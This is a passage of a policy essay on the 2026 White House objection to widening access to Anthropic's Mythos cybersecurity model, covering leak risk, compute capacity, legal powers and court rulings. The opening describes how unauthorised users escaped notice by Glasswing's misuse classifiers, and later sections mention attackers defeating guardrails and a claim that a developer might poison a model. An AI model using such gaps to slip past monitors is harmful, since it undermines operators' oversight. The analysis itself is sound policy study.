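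The intrusion also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. Two weeks passed between the first access and Bloomberg's report, and Anthropic's wording suggests it learned of the problem from someone else. The group avoided hacking, so Glasswing's classifiers, which monitored for it, may have had nothing to flag. Intruders who tried to build exploits would have been easier to notice, but the classifiers would not have stopped them automatically if the vendor's systems had the same settings as Glasswing.

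The reports describe people using the model on someone else's computers, which limited the damage because Anthropic could cut them off once it had identified them. It couldn't do that if a foreign government stole a copy of the model itself. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but he offered no evidence beyond that inference.

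### Whether more members meant more risk

Lindner also made the clearest public argument for keeping the program small. He said a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access to Mythos, and that each company Anthropic added increased the risk.

A calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how quickly such a risk can grow. Suppose each organization independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking access to an outsider during the program. The chance that none of *n* organizations leaks is then 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The table gives results for 50 organizations (roughly the original membership), 120 (the size Anthropic proposed in April), and 200 (roughly the size after the June expansion). It also includes lower and higher chances per organization.

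| Chance of a leak per organization | 50 members | 120 members | 200 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 45% | 63% |
| 5% | 92% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

If each organization had a 0.5% chance of leaking, Anthropic's April plan would have roughly doubled the risk of a leak, adding 23 percentage points. It would have added only about 6 points if every member were very secure. If members were as likely to leak as Lindner feared, it would have added about 7 points, because a leak was already almost certain with the first 50. The objection is strongest between these extremes, but nobody outside the program knows the true figure.

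The calculation wrongly assumes that every organization was equally secure. If the 50 original members each had a 0.5% chance of a leak and the 70 newcomers each had a 0.1% chance, the total risk would rise from 22% to only 27%. If the newcomers each had a 2% chance, it would rise to 81%. The newcomers' security therefore mattered more than their number. They reportedly managed critical digital infrastructure, but organizations that do so range from specialist technology companies to understaffed utilities. A very large company may also be risky even with excellent security, because it has so many employees.

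Failures can also be connected, because members might share a contractor or cloud provider, and a single breach there could expose many of them at once. For the same average risk per member, such connections make a leak less likely overall but larger when one happens. The April breach involved a supplier to Anthropic, so that risk would have existed whether there were 50 members or 500.

The harm from a leak depends on who gets access. The forum members apparently wanted to play with a new model. A leak to the intelligence services of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, which Anthropic's launch announcement named as sources of attacks on infrastructure, would be far worse.

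The largest omission is that each new member can use the model to find and repair flaws, which leaves fewer for attackers to use. If the chance of a leak doubled, the extra repairs would have to halve the damage from a leak to cancel out the added risk. That would be hard for 70 organizations to do in a few weeks, especially as owners were slow to fix the flaws Mythos had already found. But the repairs would also protect against attackers who used another model or none, so the comparison understates their value.

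Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more in the long run, but warned that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies released them carelessly. Their warning supports expanding access in stages, but it does not show whether the right number for May was 50 or 120. Neither the administration nor Anthropic has published an analysis that answers that question.

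There was a respectable case for not leaving the decision to Anthropic alone. Twelve days before the objection became public, Schneier and Lie (2026) argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a democratic society should not let a for-profit company make such choices. Their argument supports giving the public some authority over access, but it is not by itself a reason to keep the 70 out, because it applies equally to a company that is too restrictive and one that is too generous.

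### GPT-5.5 and the limits of restricting one model

On 30 April, the day after the objection became public, the AI Security Institute released its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model completed the simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos, and beat Mythos on a range of the smaller puzzles, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With only ten attempts each, the difference between two successes and three could easily be luck. Anthropic had estimated at launch that a competitor would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, but the institute published these results 23 days after the launch.

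Mythos kept some of its lead. In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The institute now put GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the industrial simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The same post shows that any lead was likely to be short. In February the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The White House's objection delayed Anthropic's expansion by about five weeks, roughly a quarter of that doubling time. By September Anthropic was describing its newer models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the strongest it had released for cybersecurity work, and Fable was open to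 the public.

Although GPT-5.5 and Mythos had similar abilities, they differed in who could use them and with what restrictions. GPT-5.5 was already generally available, as Schneier said, but OpenAI had put strict guardrails on the public version and gave versions with fewer guardrails only to vetted defenders, through a program called Trusted Access. Glasswing members used Mythos without any automatic blocking, so a leaked Mythos account was probably more useful to an attacker than an ordinary GPT-5.5 account. How much more useful depended on how hard OpenAI's guardrails were to get around. The administration came to doubt such protections in June, when it acted over the safeguards on Fable 5.

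OpenAI was expanding its own restricted program at the time. Axios reported that it was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and US allies sign up for the less guarded models, and mentioned no White House objection. Concern about what such models could do does not clearly explain why officials would hold back Anthropic's vetted users but not OpenAI's. Officials have not publicly explained the difference. They may have trusted OpenAI's vetting more, especially after the April breach, or considered government users safer than private ones.

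In May, an attacker could try to get hold of Mythos, try to defeat the guardrails on GPT-5.5, or build a system around cheap open models. Keeping Glasswing at about 50 members made the first option somewhat harder but did not affect the other two. The same alternatives also reduced the objection's harm to defenders. An organization waiting for Mythos could apply to OpenAI's program or use models already on sale to look for flaws, as Carlini and colleagues had advised everyone outside Glasswing to do.

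## The computing-capacity reason and the government's own use of Mythos

According to one of the Journal's unnamed sources, the White House also objected because Anthropic might not have enough compute (the chips and data-center capacity needed to run a model) to add 70 organizations without hampering the government's own use of Mythos.

Anthropic was short of compute that spring, but it had ordinary ways to protect an important customer from the shortage, and many of the federal agencies that wanted Mythos were still waiting for permission to use it.

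### How extra users can slow a model down

A large model runs on a group of specialized chips that hold it in memory. The chips process the text a user sends and then produce the reply one token at a time, with a new round of calculation for each token. They can handle requests from many users at once, but past a certain limit, requests wait in a queue or everyone's replies slow down.

The computing capacity a customer uses depends on how much text the model reads and writes for it. Searching for vulnerabilities uses a lot, because a security team scanning a large codebase would probably run many copies of Mythos at once, as Anthropic's own researchers had.

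A company that runs short of computing capacity can cap each customer's usage, raise prices, serve some customers first, or reserve chips for one customer. The Journal's article noted that AI companies can give priority to users such as the government.

As a simplified example, suppose Anthropic has a fixed amount of capacity for Mythos, every organization wants as much as it can get, and the government counts as one organization. The table compares splitting capacity equally with reserving 2% of it for the government.

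| Organizations | Equal split: share for each, including the government | Reserved: government's share | Reserved: share for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 120 | 0.83% | 2% | 0.82% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 2% | 0.49% |

If computing capacity is split equally, expanding access from 50 to 120 organizations cuts the government's share by more than half. If the government's share is reserved, it loses nothing, and the other 119 organizations each get only slightly less than they would under an equal split.

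The example understates the White House's concern by treating the government as a single user. If Anthropic reserved 2% of its Mythos capacity for each of the 15 Cabinet departments, it would tie up 30%, and other members would certainly notice. But the example is too pessimistic about adding members, because customers don't all want the maximum all the time, and new members don't slow anyone down while there are idle chips.

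Reserving capacity for the government would also depend on Anthropic keeping its promise. According to Axios, some Defense officials still insisted in April that Anthropic could not be trusted to be there when the military needed it, a claim Anthropic denied. An official who shared that view might have preferred fewer competing users to a promise of priority. No source reports that the two sides discussed reserved capacity, so it isn't clear whether officials considered it.

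### How short of compute Anthropic was

The shortage was public knowledge. Amodei told a developer conference on 6 May that the company had had "difficulties with compute", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). He said revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at an annualized rate of 80 times, when Anthropic had planned for 10 times. That means they roughly tripled over the quarter, against planned growth of about 80%, so by the end of March Anthropic had something like 1.7 times the demand it had prepared for.

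Limited computing capacity affected Anthropic's ordinary customers. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) described aggressive caps on usage and a shift to usage-based pricing. Anthropic had acknowledged on 20 April that growth had hurt reliability and performance for users on its free, Pro, Max and Team plans, especially at peak hours.

Several White House advisers, including former AI czar David Sacks, had speculated that scarce compute was one reason for the limited launch of Mythos. A draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally made public gives this some support. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to serve, and wrote that it would have to make the model much more efficient before any general release, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*.

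Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the accusation had grown louder as Anthropic's reliability problems became an industry talking point. Anthropic maintained that it had restricted Mythos purely for safety. The draft suggests that cost would have delayed a general release even if safety was the deciding reason. But Sacks was speculating about why Anthropic had not offered Mythos more widely at launch. A company could lack the capacity to serve the whole public and still have plenty for 120 organizations.

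Anthropic issued its denial, "Compute is not a constraint", on 1 May, five days before Amodei's remark about difficulties. Axios printed an ellipsis right after those words, so Anthropic may have qualified them in a part that Axios cut. Even without a qualification, the two statements are compatible. Anthropic was answering a question about adding Mythos users, and it could have had enough compute for a small program it prioritized while being short overall.

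The program appears to have been small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The company's $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing came to about $2 million for each original member. At that rate, another 70 organizations would use $140 million. Anthropic's revenue in April was running at more than $30 billion a year, so that would have equaled less than two days of sales, or just under 2% of sales over three months if the newcomers had used it all in that time.

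Prices are an imperfect guide to computing use. Members may have used more than their credits covered, and Mythos may have needed especially scarce types of chip. Still, actual use would have to be several times the estimate before 70 organizations seriously strained the company's total capacity. The worry makes more sense if Anthropic had set aside only a small pool of chips for Mythos and could not easily enlarge it, but nobody outside the company knows whether it had.

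### When new capacity arrived

Anthropic could not fix the shortage quickly. Its chief financial officer explained in an interview, published as Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, that a company can't buy a gigawatt of compute and have it delivered the next week, so it has to forecast demand far ahead and sometimes gets the forecast wrong. A gigawatt here measures the electric power that the chips and their data centers draw.

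Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom on 6 April, the day before it launched Mythos. The Amazon deal followed two weeks later, and Anthropic added one with SpaceX on 6 May. The dates are the ones the companies gave in advance:

| Partner | Announced | Size | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | 6 April | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Amazon | 20 April | Up to 5 gigawatts | "Meaningful compute" within three months; nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
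| SpaceX | 6 May | Over 0.3 gigawatts | Within the month |

The largest capacity figures mattered least to the objection, because the Google and Broadcom capacity would not be available in 2026. Broadcom told US securities regulators that its part would be about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Amazon was due to deliver some chips between April and June, but Anthropic did not say how many. So when officials objected in late April, they had fair grounds to think the shortage would take months to ease.

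The SpaceX deal changed that a week after the objection became public. It gave Anthropic all of the Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic said the new capacity would directly help Pro and Max subscribers. On the day of the announcement, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paying customers and raised the limits for businesses that build on its Opus models.

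The computing worry was much harder to justify from 6 May onward than it had been in April. If Anthropic could double its subscribers' limits, it could probably also find room for 70 more organizations, unless Mythos depended on chips that the SpaceX deal did not free up. Anthropic runs its models on three families of chips, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and moves work between them. Shifting subscribers to Colossus 1 would therefore have left more of its other chips for Mythos.

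### What the government stood to lose

The National Security Agency was the government's best-known user of Mythos. It is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two sources told Axios in April that the agency was using the model anyway, and one of them said other parts of the department were too. Axios could not determine how the agency was using it, although most organizations with access were scanning their own systems for weaknesses.

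It is also unclear where the agency ran Mythos. Commercial members might not have competed with it for chips if it used computers set apart for classified work, but if it used the same service as everyone else, the agency would have been an obvious candidate for priority.

The Decoder's *The White House weighs whether Anthropic's Mythos is too valuable* reported in April that intelligence agencies were testing Mythos, as was CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. An administration official told Axios that every agency "except War" wanted to use Anthropic.

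The White House budget office was preparing for federal agencies to use Mythos. On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, sent an email with the subject "Mythos Model Access" to Cabinet departments, including Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State. Bloomberg reviewed the email, and the Miami Herald also ran Bloomberg's report, as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. Barbaccia wrote that his office was setting up protections that would allow agencies to begin using the model, and was working with AI companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version". He told officials to expect more information in the coming weeks, but did not promise access or give a date.

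This email is the strongest support for the computing-capacity concern. If the White House expected a dozen or more departments to start scanning their networks with Mythos within weeks, it had reason to care how much capacity would be left by then. A shortage would have affected future government users more than the National Security Agency.

Those users were slow to adopt Mythos. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 10 June by the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, reported that senior technology officials were still frustrated about the model. The article drew on five anonymous people and also ran in Defense One as *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. Some agencies wanted to know how they should use Mythos to scan for flaws, and others wanted to know why they didn't have it. One person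 said many chief information officers "are arbitrarily blocked" while they watch private companies use such models, and described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic. Another said nobody had briefed them.

They blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, may also have led the objection to the 70 organizations. The office did not respond to Kelley and DiMolfetta's request for comment. With no guidance from the White House, Anthropic had briefed the agencies' technology chiefs itself in early May.

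A fourth person was more forgiving, saying that frustration varied between agencies and that the cyber director's office had in some cases lobbied for wider access to advanced models. The person also said Mythos was no "magical silver bullet". An agency would still have to check each flaw the model reported and decide what to do about it, so an agency without the staff for that work would have gained little from early access.

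Agencies were waiting for permission and instructions, which the White House could have given them without any new data center. None of the complaints in the article is about slow replies or too few chips. Keeping 70 organizations out may have protected the intelligence agencies' share of Mythos, but much of the civilian government had no share yet. The delays also make it unlikely that the government had "apparently sought to monopolise" the model's abilities for its own use, as The Next Web suggested, since it would then presumably have let its own agencies use the model.

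### Whether the June expansion counts against the computing reason

The expansion on 2 June brought the total to about 200 organizations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). This seems inconsistent with the concern about computing capacity, because if 120 organizations were too many in April, 200 should have been worse.

New capacity could explain the difference. Anthropic needed about two-thirds more Mythos capacity to give each of 200 organizations the share that each of 120 would have had in April. It needed four times as much to match what the first 50 had. The SpaceX chips were due by early June, and some of Amazon's by the end of that month. The load would also have grown gradually, because each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. No source says how much of the new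 capacity was running by 2 June or how much of it went to Mythos.

In its announcement, Anthropic gives credit to several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, software maintainers and the US government, and does not mention compute. The omission is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic had already denied that compute was a constraint and so had little reason to mention it again.

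The expansion is therefore only weak evidence against the computing reason. The four weeks before it are stronger evidence, because Anthropic had enough new capacity on 6 May to double its subscribers' limits, yet the 70 organizations were still waiting. If compute had been the main obstacle, officials could have asked for guaranteed capacity and let the expansion go ahead in early May. Most likely, compute was a secondary worry, held by some officials and reasonable for a week or two, while security concerns kept the objection in place.

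## How an unwritten objection could bind a private company

No one has shown that Anthropic had to accept either of the officials' reasons, yet it kept the 70 organizations waiting through May. It may have feared what the government could do next, so the legal powers available to officials in April matter, even though no source reports that they invoked any of them.

### The laws officials might have turned to

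Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a podcast released on 8 May, discussed why the executive branch lacked clear authority to demand vetting before release. Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI. To stop the expansion by law, officials would have had to adapt a statute written for another purpose:

| Law | What it mainly lets the government do | Formal step it requires |
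|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I (50 U.S.C. § 4511) | Put its own orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense | A written order or allocation |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (50 U.S.C. §§ 1701–1702) | Regulate or block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad |
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4801 onward) | Require a license to send technology abroad or release it to foreign nationals | A rule, or a letter to one company |
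| Supply-chain provisions (10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Keep a supplier out of sensitive government systems | A written finding and notice to Congress |

The Defense Production Act best fits the concern about computing capacity. Congress passed it in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, as Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) explains. Officials who feared that new users would slow the government's work could have used it to make Anthropic serve federal agencies first, without denying anyone access.

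The Defense Production Act's power to put government orders first fits the security worry poorly, because serving one customer first doesn't mean refusing another. Officials could have tried to argue that the Act's wider power to allocate services and facilities covered access to Mythos. The law firm Jones Walker describes that power as largely untested since the Korean War. Section 4511 also requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce and essential to defense, and the government must be unable to meet its needs otherwise without seriously disrupting that market. Officials worried about leaks would want fewer users whether or not access was scarce.

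Commerce Department regulations under the Act (15 C.F.R. part 700) also normally require a priority order to be signed and to state its rating and delivery date. A company can challenge such an order in court, as Business Today (2026) noted after Hegseth threatened in February to use the Act against Anthropic. He wanted to force the company to supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms, which is nearly the opposite of stopping it from supplying others. The Institute for Law & AI stressed that what the Act allows depends entirely on what the government demands, so even a successful use in February would have settled little about the 70.

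The emergency powers act also has a gap, because it requires a foreign interest. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, says the Treasury has used the act to restrict cloud-based services to Russia, so it may cover a model that people use over the internet. But *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a personal newsletter, assumed that the 70 were mostly American companies. If so, the president usually had no foreign party's dealings to block. Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order, covers foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology, but it was designed for imports. The act also bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

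Export-control law offered the fastest route, since officials could have used it to put Anthropic under a legal duty in a day without the public knowing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce does not publish these letters and has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers who might help develop weapons of mass destruction.

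But letting someone use a model probably does not count as an export. A Mythos user sends text to a server and receives text back, but never gets the model's weights, the numbers that would let someone run a copy. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.13, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using a model is not a release. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not reveal it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

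The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. The essay counters that a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though slowly and imperfectly, and the rules still do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreign national as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, saw another argument for the government. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But he noted that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. Trump's Commerce Department had also announced in May 2025 that it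 was rescinding the Biden-era rule that covered model weights.

Even on the government's reading, these rules concern foreigners. Commerce could not have used an export letter to make Anthropic refuse an American company whose American staff would use Mythos. It could have made the expansion impractical by requiring licenses for foreign employees, but the original members employed foreigners too, and a letter that also covered them would have disrupted their work. In June, Commerce did send Anthropic a letter about its next models, and Rozenshtein identifies it as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model. In April, Anthropic's lawyers could have imagined such a letter, but they had no precedent for one.

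The government's firmest power was over its own purchases. The two supply-chain statutes let the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, but neither lets him choose that supplier's private customers. Hegseth came close to claiming that power in February, when he told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported that instruction, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They had already said that the February directives did not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. So even a defense contractor among the 70 could have used Mythos to check its commercial software.

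A government customer can also negotiate for control through its contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives great power to the agency that negotiates the terms, and that those terms can then become the administration's policy. A clause requiring federal consent before Anthropic added Mythos users would have been binding, but no source mentions one.

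Trump could not have filled these gaps simply by issuing an order to Anthropic. Under the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a presidential order needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution. If Anthropic had gone ahead in May, officials would have had no clearly lawful way to stop it, though they did have ways to retaliate.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

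Anthropic had recently seen how quickly the administration could act. In February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and ordered the designation when the deadline came. That afternoon, Trump warned in a post of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. The same day, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its government-wide AI service and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, took these details from the agencies' own messages. None of this concerned Mythos, but it happened two months before the White House objected to the expansion.

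Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Judge Lin noted that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's forecasts. Over a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

The California injunction protected Anthropic from the government-wide ban but left agencies free to stop using Claude for lawful reasons. Judge Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's instruction by "quietly declining" to give contractors new work. Civilian agencies could also have quietly decided not to pursue Mythos.

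The White House could also offer Anthropic a return to government systems. According to Axios, it had at one point considered an executive order to remove the company from them entirely. By the week of the objection, it was drafting guidance that would bring the company back. Officials could have shelved that draft without explanation, and Anthropic could not have sued to make them finish it. This was probably their strongest leverage, but its connection to the objection is inferred from timing. No source reports that an official tied the guidance to the 70 organizations.

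Some evidence suggests that officials treated the disputes separately. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a May CNBC interview in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The Pentagon, not the White House, had imposed the designation, so the officials who objected to the expansion may not have been able to lift it in return for a delay.

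The government also had a different kind of influence as a Mythos user. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* argued in early May that officials could object to wider access as customers who did not want worse service. It also described the restriction as "a phone call from the Chief of Staff", but gave no source, and no news report says Wiles made such a call. The government's influence probably did not come mainly from money, because Anthropic told the California court that it was helping to secure critical software at no cost to its national security customers.

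Federal use of Mythos also helped Anthropic in court. The company cited its cooperation with agencies as evidence in the California case, and Judge Lin later relied on it, reasoning that officials would be unlikely to try to work with a company they believed to be a saboteur. A public quarrel over the 70 would have put that cooperation at risk, but Anthropic had some leverage because the agencies wanted the model.

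Anthropic's stock listing is the most speculative source of pressure. The company joined the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company that hopes to sell shares has good reason to avoid a new dispute with the government, and some of Anthropic's investors had raised concerns after the February orders. But no source connects the listing to the company's decision in April, almost seven months earlier. Investors also seem to have tolerated the existing dispute. The appeals court noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion since the Pentagon excluded it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

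### The rulings on the designation

A second dispute with the administration would have come at a bad time for Anthropic in late April, when it could not know how its lawsuits would end and the signs from Washington were poor. When the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend one designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The court heard the case on 19 May, while the 70 were still waiting. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges appeared doubtful of Anthropic's arguments.

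Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process by acting without giving it notice or a chance to respond. She also found that the designation under § 3252 violated that statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as applying to covert acts, not to a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for that fear.

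Anthropic argued that Trump exceeded his authority when he told every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin held that the company had not shown this, though she still found the order retaliatory. A president has much stronger legal authority to instruct his own agencies than to instruct a private company.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic, upholding the designation under § 4713. That section is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain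 Risk Designation*).

The rulings conflict partly because they involve different statutes and partly because the courts read the events differently. Judge Lin concluded that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its public statements, partly because his department complained in a memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit majority blamed the contract dispute instead, since the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years while the company campaigned for AI safety. It also thought the need for speed justified excluding Anthropic before hearing its objections.

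Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". According to the National Law Review analysis, the court's reasoning could extend to a software company that can push updates or cut off a customer who has not paid, which might now count as a supply-chain risk. The ruling gives officials more leverage in future informal requests to suppliers, but it came too late to explain why Anthropic held back in May.

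On 13 October Anthropic asked the same judges or the full court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor, let Hegseth skip the required notice, departed from the court's own due process rulings and ignored evidence of retaliation. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

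The § 4713 designation stays in force, but the California court has permanently blocked the one under § 3252. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create legal risk for contractors that rely on Claude.

### Why nobody sued over the April objection

A company that thinks an agency has broken the law usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review "final agency action" (5 U.S.C. § 704). Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and legal consequences follow from it.

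An informal decision can pass that test. Judge Lin held that Hegseth's social media post to contractors was final because a Cabinet secretary had announced an immediate, unqualified ban and nothing suggested that compliance was optional. She rejected similar claims against five agencies, including Commerce and NASA. They had begun to drop Claude after Trump's post, but Anthropic had not shown that they had made a final decision.

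The April objection looks more like an unfinished step than a final decision, since officials reportedly asked Anthropic to hold off while talks continued. To challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act, Anthropic would have had to show that officials had made a final decision and that ignoring it had legal consequences. It would also have had to sue an agency. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, and courts have generally taken the same view of staff who only advise him.

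Proof would also have been a problem. In the designation case, the government had to hand over its file, which weakened its position. Its entire rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." No comparable documents about the 70 are known to exist.

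A constitutional claim might have avoided some of these obstacles, since courts often let plaintiffs in such cases seek evidence beyond the agency's file. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten a company's business relationships to suppress speech. But officials may try to persuade companies, and no source reports that they threatened Anthropic over the expansion.

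Anthropic was publicly thanking the administration for its partnership and was unwilling to sue. The organizations waiting for access would have had trouble suing in its place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued over federal pressure on platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing the posts. A court could have found that Anthropic likewise had its own reasons for withholding Mythos, and even a ruling against the White House would not have required the company to give anyone access. By contrast, the June directive was a written government order, and a company called Legion Legaltech sued over it within 11 days.

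A suit over the 70 would also probably have become moot before a final ruling, because Anthropic expanded the program 34 days after the objection became public. In the litigation over the designation, Judge Lin took 17 days to grant a preliminary injunction and 171 to reach a final ruling, and the D.C. Circuit took 200. Courts do sometimes hear disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon to litigate.

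Officials may have seen no need to put the objection in writing while they were already talking to the company and it was willing to wait. The lack of a written objection does not show that they wanted to avoid a lawsuit, because a formal export-control letter would also have been hard to challenge. Congress exempted such decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

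### Whether Anthropic agreed

Anthropic may have waited because it thought the officials' objection had merit. It had restricted Mythos on its own initiative, and had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use it. Amodei, its chief executive, called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models in an essay on 10 June, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Rozenshtein quotes him as wanting the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of any of these that proved unacceptably risky. Someone with those views could accept a delay on security grounds. But Amodei also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the April objection came with no known safeguards or published assessment.

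Anthropic probably did not fully agree with the objection, because it had proposed adding the 70 organizations and presumably thought this was safe. Officials may have changed its mind, perhaps by pressing it about the contractor breach or sharing intelligence, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Fear is also only a partial explanation. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon in February despite explicit threats. In June, by David Sacks's account, it refused an informal request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and gave way only when Commerce sent its letter. In both cases the company was protecting something it cared about a great deal. It had told the Pentagon that dropping its limits on surveillance and weapons would betray its founding purpose, and Fable 5 was a new commercial product.

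The 70 organizations were a much smaller matter. Anthropic was subsidizing Glasswing, so a few weeks' delay cost it little money, while good relations with the White House might help it regain government business and end an expensive legal fight. Anthropic most likely held back because refusing might have hurt it more than waiting, whether or not anyone threatened it. By the same reasoning, the objection would probably have lost much of its force if officials had kept it up for a year or aimed it at a product the company depended on.

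## Who got access in May, how the block ended, and what the delay meant for defenders

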